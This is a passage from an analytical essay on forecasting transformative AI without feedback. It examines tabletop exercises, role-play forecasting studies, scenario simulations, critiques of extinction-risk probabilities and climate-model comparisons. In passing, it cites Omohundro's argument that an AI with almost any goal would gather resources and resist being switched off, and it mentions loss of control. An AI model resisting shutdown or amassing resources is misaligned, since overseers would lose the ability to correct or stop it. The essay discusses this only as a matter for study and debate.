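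A later RAND report of this kind, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), lists capabilities that would help in a biological crisis, including early warning systems and ways to monitor the spread of dangerous technology.

### Learning the designer's assumptions

The main objection to these exercises is that players learn what the designer believes about AI, and may mistake it for experience. Even a small rule can have a large effect. Suppose a laboratory assigns four dice to each project, and a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. Its chance of success each turn is:

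1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%

If the designer lets a five count as well, the chance rises to 1 − (4/6)⁴, or about 80%. If transformative AI requires five successful projects, each building on the last, it takes almost ten turns on average when only a six counts, and just over six turns when a five counts too. In a game of eight turns, players would usually get transformative AI under the second rule but not under the first. They might leave with a strong impression of how quickly AI could arrive that came from the designer's choice of which rolls counted as success.

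Avin and colleagues admit that their game assumes fairly rapid progress, partly because a realistic game about the politics of 2100 would be hard to run and partly because rapid progress makes the game more exciting. They tell players this in every debrief, which should help, but a warning at the end may not undo the effect of several hours of vivid experience.

The results of an exercise can also reflect its designers' own assumptions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario, and the group's exercise in turn starts from a point in that scenario. If players keep behaving as the scenario describes, this may be because the scenario is realistic or because the exercise leads them that way. The group chose to start in April 2027 because it was the last moment in the scenario that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction",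 so players spend the whole session in the part the group trusts least.

Organisers can correct an exercise's starting point as AI develops, but they can't yet correct what happens after it. For example, a session that a Montréal group advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* begins in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

Supporters reply that the exercises aren't meant to predict anything. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post, claims that exercises build "muscle memory" for decisions under pressure, help people see a crisis from other sides, and expose blind spots. A fire drill is useful even if the real fire starts in a different room from the one in the drill, because people have learned where the exits are and who is in charge.

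This is a good reply about overlooked options. An official who discovers in an exercise that nobody knows how to shut down a fleet of infected robots has learned something true about the present, however unlikely the scenario. The reply is less convincing about coordination, since none of these organisers has tested whether people who took part cope better with a later crisis. They could test this by letting a random half of the applicants play and then giving everyone a different scenario, written by somebody else. They could also ask another group to discuss the same crisis for two hours without roles, to see whether role-playing uncovers anything that an ordinary meeting would miss.

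### Whether role-players predict real decisions

Some role-plays have been good predictors, though not of AI. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, disguised real conflicts with known outcomes and asked people to choose the most likely decision from a list. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, with students who used only their judgment and other students who acted out the conflict. Averaged over six conflicts, the role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. The game theorists were right 37% of the time and the students using their judgment 28%.

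Critics suggested that Green's conflicts may not have suited game theory. He therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasting research, and dropped the one earlier conflict in which the parties didn't interact. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reports how often each method was right:

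| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment dispute between managers | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
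| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Game theorists did better on the three new conflicts than on the old ones (39% compared with 26%), so the critics were partly right. But role-players did better than game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Experience didn't help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with five or more were right 29% of the time.

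The real decision was always on the list in these experiments, but nobody can write a complete list of what a government might do about superintelligence. Green also used only eight conflicts, which he chose himself. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2020) gives similar figures from five real situations. Role-playing was right in 56% of 143 predictions, and experts' unaided opinions were right in 16% of 172. This is probably not independent support, because Green took three of his conflicts from earlier research on role-playing.

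Imagining the other side's position apparently works less well than acting it out. Avin and colleagues cite later research in which experts and novices both forecast badly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. One person may struggle to work out how several people with different goals will react to each other. Playing a role also seems to give people some of the biases that go with it. Green describes an experiment in which people read the same account of a legal dispute, some as the complainant's lawyer and some as the defendant's, and the two groups came to different views of what a fair judgment would be.

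A correct role-play can still be useless if nobody believes it. In the 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators to see how a new market would work. The result was so different from what they expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

### Trying the method on AI disputes

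Role-playing seems suited to predicting how rivals in an AI race would respond to a large change. At best, it might show how governments would react if a company announced that it had automated its own research. But Green's students only had to predict decisions. In an AI exercise, somebody also has to decide what the technology can do and when, and role-playing doesn't help with that.

Researchers could test this on AI disputes that will soon be settled, such as negotiations over a bill or an export rule. They would run role-plays before the decision and compare them with what happens. Suppose role-players are right 62% of the time and other forecasters 31%, as in Green's results, and each method makes one forecast per dispute. Treating the forecasts as independent, the standard error of the difference over n disputes is:

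√((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.31 × 0.69) / n) ≈ 0.67 / √n

The difference of 0.31 equals two standard errors with about 19 disputes. Researchers would need about 37 for an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. Collecting that many would take a few years, but it is far fewer than the hundreds of questions needed to separate two forecasters of nearly equal skill. A good result would make it more reasonable to trust the human side of AI exercises, at least while AI remains similar enough to today's for players to understand their roles.

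### Worlds that can run again

After its forecasting tournament, IARPA ran a programme called FOCUS on "what if" forecasts. Nobody can score such a forecast in the real world if its condition never occurs, so FOCUS used simulated worlds, including a computer strategy game, to make scoring possible.

Researchers can return a simulation to a saved position, change one decision and run it again. If chance plays a part, they can do this many times. Suppose war breaks out in 30 of 100 reruns. A forecaster who gave it a 40% chance was off by about 10 percentage points, and one who gave it 70% was off by about 40.

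A single run would be much less informative. If war happened to break out, the worse forecaster would get the better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.36. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second comes from uncertainty the forecaster can't remove. Reruns give a good estimate of q, so people can learn how wrong they were without waiting for hundreds of questions to resolve. This is much better feedback than anyone gets on forecasts about AI.

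However, forecasters can also do well by learning the strategy game's fixed rules about how armies fight and how research leads to new technology, which teaches them nothing about real armies or research. Researchers would have to check whether the people who improved also became better at forecasting a different game, and then real events. The game is still more independent than a tabletop exercise in one respect, because its rules determine the outcome and a facilitator can't adjust it to make it seem plausible.

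### Practising on hard puzzles

Another approach is to train the reasoning that AI's future might require, rather than simulate that future. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), the LessWrong user Raemon proposes practising on difficult problems with clear answers. Raemon started with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little mathematics. The solver works on a puzzle until 95% sure of the answer, checks it, and then thinks about how they could have solved it better. Raemon also wanted to check periodically whether the practice was helping with real work, and to look for exercises closer to that work.

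The practice could improve calibration, since someone who feels 95% sure of their answers but gets four puzzles in ten wrong will soon notice their overconfidence. It is harder to say whether it could improve judgment about AI. Raemon had tried the method for only a couple of weeks and thought it was too early to know whether it worked.

Raemon sketched a way to test whether skill at one kind of problem carries over to another. A large group would work on several very different kinds of problem over a few months, in random order. If, for example, people who reach history after physics and programming do better at it than people who start with it, the earlier subjects must have taught them something useful for history, unless they improved simply by getting used to the course. Raemon wanted to include a control group to check for that. The plan is worth trying because the other kinds of practice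 leave it unclear whether skills transfer, though a positive result would apply only to subjects with known answers.

Some readers doubted that puzzles train the right skill. One argued that feedback works well in engineering, where people know what they are trying to build, but poorly at the beginning of a science, when they don't yet know what to ask. Charles Darwin set out on the *Beagle* assuming that species never changed, and exercises would hardly have led him to question that. Raemon replied that people already drift towards work that is easy to measure, and that the aim is to invent better feedback for the questions they avoid. Forecasters of transformative AI have to solve problems that others have stated, such as how much faster research would go with ten times as many researchers, but they may also have to notice a possibility that nobody has thought to ask about.

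## Whether judgment without a practice loop should count

Forecasters can practise on benchmarks, old technologies and role-played crises, but not on the arrival of transformative AI itself. Some people conclude that nobody's judgment about it deserves attention. Their argument has four steps:

1. People acquire skilled judgment only by practising with feedback.
2. Nobody has practised judging transformative AI with feedback, because it hasn't happened.
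3. So nobody's judgment about transformative AI is skilled.
4. So nobody's judgment about it deserves special weight.

"Special weight" here means more weight than an intelligent outsider's guess. The argument shows only that a forecaster's standing is no reason to believe a forecast, not that the forecast is wrong.

The second step is hard to dispute, at least for long-run questions, but the first is too strong because a good theory can make up for a lack of practice. Edmond Halley, who died in 1742, correctly predicted that a comet would return in 1758. Nobody had predicted a comet's return before, but Newton's theory of gravity allowed him to work out its path.

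### The case against using the probabilities

A stronger version of the argument allows for cases like Halley's. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply it to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways in which a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail:

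- The forecaster can point to similar past events, as car insurers do. But the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- The forecaster can use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
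- The forecaster can point to a good record on other questions. But if someone who was excellent at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

They also point to how widely the estimates vary. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

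Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores on everyday questions can't expose someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster gets the better Brier score.

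That number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so their luck differs too. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 would be enough. If all the events had true chances below 1%, the cautious forecaster's average disadvantage would be 0.000033 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.00058. The number of questions needed would then be roughly:

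n = (1.645 × 0.00058 / 0.000033)² ≈ 800

People can therefore detect this kind of exaggeration in a field with hundreds of comparable rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction from AI, because there is no such set of events to test anyone on.

Their conclusion is partly political. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it needs reasons it can explain to the public. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately, and they accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably continue to.

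They haven't withdrawn the claim about probabilities, and they repeat in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that estimates of AI risk lack "meaningful epistemic foundations". Their policy views have become slightly less absolute. In 2024 they told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they still prefer other measures, but they call export controls on chips a modest step and accept that precaution is sometimes warranted and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

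### Arguments that other people can check

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition, whereas other people can test a published argument. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of 95 AI predictions, considered expert opinion nearly worthless for predicting when AI would arrive. But he thought some claims about the properties of AI systems were far more solid, because they depended more on arguments than on expertise. One example was Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Armstrong illustrated the difference with the iPhone. People failed to predict when it would arrive, but once it did, it faced competition and copying like any other product.

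Armstrong's low opinion of timeline experts relied partly on the misread spreadsheet column, but his point about arguments doesn't depend on it, and outsiders do check such arguments. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares each step in the usual case for extinction, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, with the evidence from 2023 to 2025, and rejects the case. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough to keep it safe. A reader can examine these disagreements without knowing who has the better forecasting record.

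A sceptic can reply that a sound argument may still not yield a probability. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect that an AI might resist being switched off, but it doesn't establish how hard the AI would resist or how often engineers would prevent this. Armstrong went on to say that the risk would be high if such AI appeared, and "high" is a judgment of degree, which people normally learn to make by seeing many cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons tournament participants gave for their estimates and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

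An explicit argument that something could happen, and why, can therefore deserve attention even if the person making it has no record of practice, but it gives much less support to a particular number.

### Splitting the question into parts

Forecasters may be able to reach an estimate by dividing the question into parts that people have practised. Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on reports from several disciplines about narrower questions, such as what it costs to train large AI systems, how they compare with brains, and whether economic growth could become explosive. Outside specialists reviewed most of the reports. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique written for a contest, found his probabilities reasonable given the reports. That suggests he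 summarised the reports fairly, but it doesn't show that the reports are right.

A sceptic would answer that nobody has practised combining the parts of such a forecast. One of Karnofsky's reports estimates when it will be affordable to train a model as big as a human brain, and implies about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Another puts the chance at 20%, based only on how long people have tried to build such AI and how much they have invested. A neuroscientist can check the first report's figures for the brain, but that doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much weight to give each report.

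Small errors also compound across steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened. The overall chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A forecaster who is ten percentage points too low on every step would get 8%, and one who is ten points too high would get 33%. Someone who is generally pessimistic or optimistic about AI will tend to err in the same direction at every step. The list of steps can also omit other routes to the same disaster, which would make the estimate too low.

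In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum writer gave probabilities to 11 claims and combined them into a 37.5% chance of catastrophe. That seemed far too high, so the writer adjusted for various biases and arrived at 3.38%. A year later, the estimate had risen to 17.42%. The adjustment for biases was a judgment about the whole question, and it changed the answer by a factor of eleven, so most of the precision in the 11 probabilities was wasted.

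Even the choice of average matters. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by taking into account how uncertain each step is, where the organisers of the contest he entered had treated 7% to 35% as a plausible range. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers argued about whether to combine different people's estimates with a simple average or with the geometric mean of the odds. Take the median forecasts of Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups at the end of their project, 20% and 0.12%:

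simple average: (20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

geometric mean of the odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%

The two methods turn the same opinions into answers that differ by a factor of about six. Election forecasters can test which method works better on hundreds of resolved questions, but the best method for elections may not be the best for a question on which people disagree this much.

Splitting the question into parts is still useful because it shows which parts are uncertain. In *My AI Opinions*, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander separately estimates how long general AI would take to spread through society, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Economists can challenge those figures with evidence about earlier technologies, even if they have no opinion on when general AI will exist.

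### What climate scientists had instead of practice

In 1970 climate scientists had never seen people warm a planet and couldn't repeat the experiment, but they still projected future warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low. Their average skill score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

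Each projection combined an assumption about human behaviour with a calculation about the planet. The assumption concerned the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused mainly by the gases people emit. In eight of the 17 projections, the forcing rose significantly faster or slower than it really did. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues worked out how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts of forcing per square metre:

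implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. In the middle scenario of a 1988 paper by James Hansen and others, warming was about 54% too high, but forcing also grew 27% faster than it did in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the projected response to forcing was about 21% too strong, which is within the uncertainty.

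The record of 14 out of 17 is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. All the projections concern the same planet over overlapping periods, and three come from the 1988 paper, so they are far from independent. Several projections from the 1970s matched the temperature record partly because two errors offset each other. These projections exaggerated the planet's response by ignoring the time the oceans take to warm, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide. Still, RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, seems justified in treating the results as evidence that today's models are right "for mostly the right reasons".

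Climate scientists managed this without repeated trials because they could rely on physics that others had already tested. Laboratory measurements had shown how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and conservation of energy applies to the climate too. The first step of the disqualifying argument is therefore false as a general rule. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they already make an exception for asteroids, but their case then depends on AI having no equivalent theory.

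The nearest equivalents are the growth of computing power and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues also consider these regularities informative. Computing power would correspond to emissions and scaling laws to the planet's response. But a scaling law mainly predicts a model's average error on data such as text. Nobody has a tested law for how much research a model with a given error can do, or for how likely people are to lose control of it. Scaling laws are also patterns in data rather than consequences of a deeper theory, so there is less reason to trust them far outside the observed range.

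People's choices are also harder to separate from forecasts about AI than from forecasts about climate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore has to include a forecast of how hard people will try to prevent it.

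AI forecasters could still copy the method. A forecaster could predict how much computing power the largest training runs will use in 2029 and, separately, what a model trained with any given amount will be able to do. If the overall forecast failed, others could see which part was wrong. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to check the models behind influential AI forecasts against what happens, and to scrutinize them as closely as climate models.

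### Dismissal is also an unpractised forecast

In *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, Messer (2026) says the event in the title "is not coming." Nobody has practised making that forecast either. If lack of practice disqualifies somebody who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance, it also disqualifies somebody who gives it 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this problem by saying that nobody knows the probability. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. Another reader of their essay objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should be helpful on balance in that case too. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". However, *A guide to understanding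 AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess".

They have a partial answer. They assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did unless there is specific evidence that it won't. There are many earlier technologies to learn from, so this is a reasonable starting point for forecasting adoption. But it doesn't support a low estimate of extinction risk, because they reject earlier transformations as a guide to that question. They have also made a checkable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. By July 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched superforecasters, so the prediction hasn't failed, but it may soon be seriously tested.

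The sceptic can also say that no forecast is necessary, because anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric", and for that reason they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. People can hold this view about freedom and government for good reasons, but it doesn't follow from anyone's lack of practice. If companies instead had to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines, the same ignorance would count in favour of restrictions.

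Views about who has to justify their forecasts also change over time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in her first Substack post that saying human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to be a bold claim. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

### Deciding without a field of experts

A government that ignores every forecast about AI has still chosen a policy. Karnofsky accepts that no established field studies when transformative AI will arrive, and that no job or qualification makes someone an expert on it. He compares relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the picture but specialise in something else. He also agrees with sceptics that the discussion is too small, homogeneous and insular. But he thinks it would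 be a mistake to wait for hundreds of experts to reach a consensus, for three reasons:

- Transformative AI might arrive first. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist, it would be foolish to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions.
- Critics are more likely to look for a flaw in the argument if people take it seriously.
- Anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on a new and important problem.

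A sceptic would answer that people could give the same reasons for acting on any frightening idea. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, almost any probability of it justifies almost any policy. Karnofsky does ask people to look hard for flaws before they act, which would rule out acting on an unsupported claim of an alien landing, but not on a detailed, mistaken theory that few qualified people had examined.

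How much this matters depends on the policy. Ignoring its other benefits, a policy is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above:

break-even chance = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss from the catastrophe)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a policy would remove 1% of the risk. If the policy costs $10 billion, it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 1%. If it costs $100 million, it breaks even at 0.01%. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups put the chance at 20% and 0.12%, so both should support the cheaper policy, but only the first should support the more expensive one. Which forecast is right matters only for policies on which the groups disagree. However, the share of the risk a policy removes is also a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some policies would increase the risk.

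*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from many kinds of harm. It lists measures that should help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on AI risks. More cautiously, it also recommends measures such as encouraging open releases of AI models, while acknowledging that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely superintelligence is, so the paper's policies still rely partly on a forecast.

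Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Governments could prepare for rapid AI progress the same way, with triggers for changing course, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for, but that is easier than deciding whether a scenario's probability is 2% or 20%.

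### Ignoring, discounting or weighing the reasons

One option is to ignore unpractised judgment. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a forum post, argues for dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' numbers, and that seems right if the question is how large the risk is. Such surveys can still be good evidence on other questions. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so the survey is good evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the worry, though it doesn't show that 10% is accurate.

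A second verdict is to discount the judgment and widen the uncertainty. People often assume this would lower estimates of AI risk, but it can raise them. Suppose two forecasters each admit a 10% chance that their reasoning is worthless, and in that case would fall back on an estimate of 5%:

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5% = 23%

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.6%

The worried forecaster's estimate hardly changes, while the confident sceptic's rises about sixfold. But the 10% and the 5% are themselves unpractised judgments, which weakens this approach. Tournament scores can't supply these figures, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risk.

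The third verdict is to weigh the reasons rather than the person. It suits claims about how something could happen, and it avoids comparing forecasters' records, which can be very difficult. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, for instance, people argue about whether the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 for transformative AI has proved less accurate than the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. One of them says that, as far as they know, Yudkowsky never gave an official timeline.

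But weighing reasons takes time and knowledge, and careful people do it differently. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, who between them wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, wrote a joint statement called *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They began by saying that some of them expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the others expected gradual economic growth.

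It still matters who gives the reasons, because many include facts that most readers can't check. A minister can sensibly trust a chip engineer on how fast computing power is likely to grow, and an economic historian on how long factories took to adopt electricity. Neither has practised using those answers to estimate the chance of catastrophe, so the minister should ask for the reasons behind any such estimate and give their confidence little weight.
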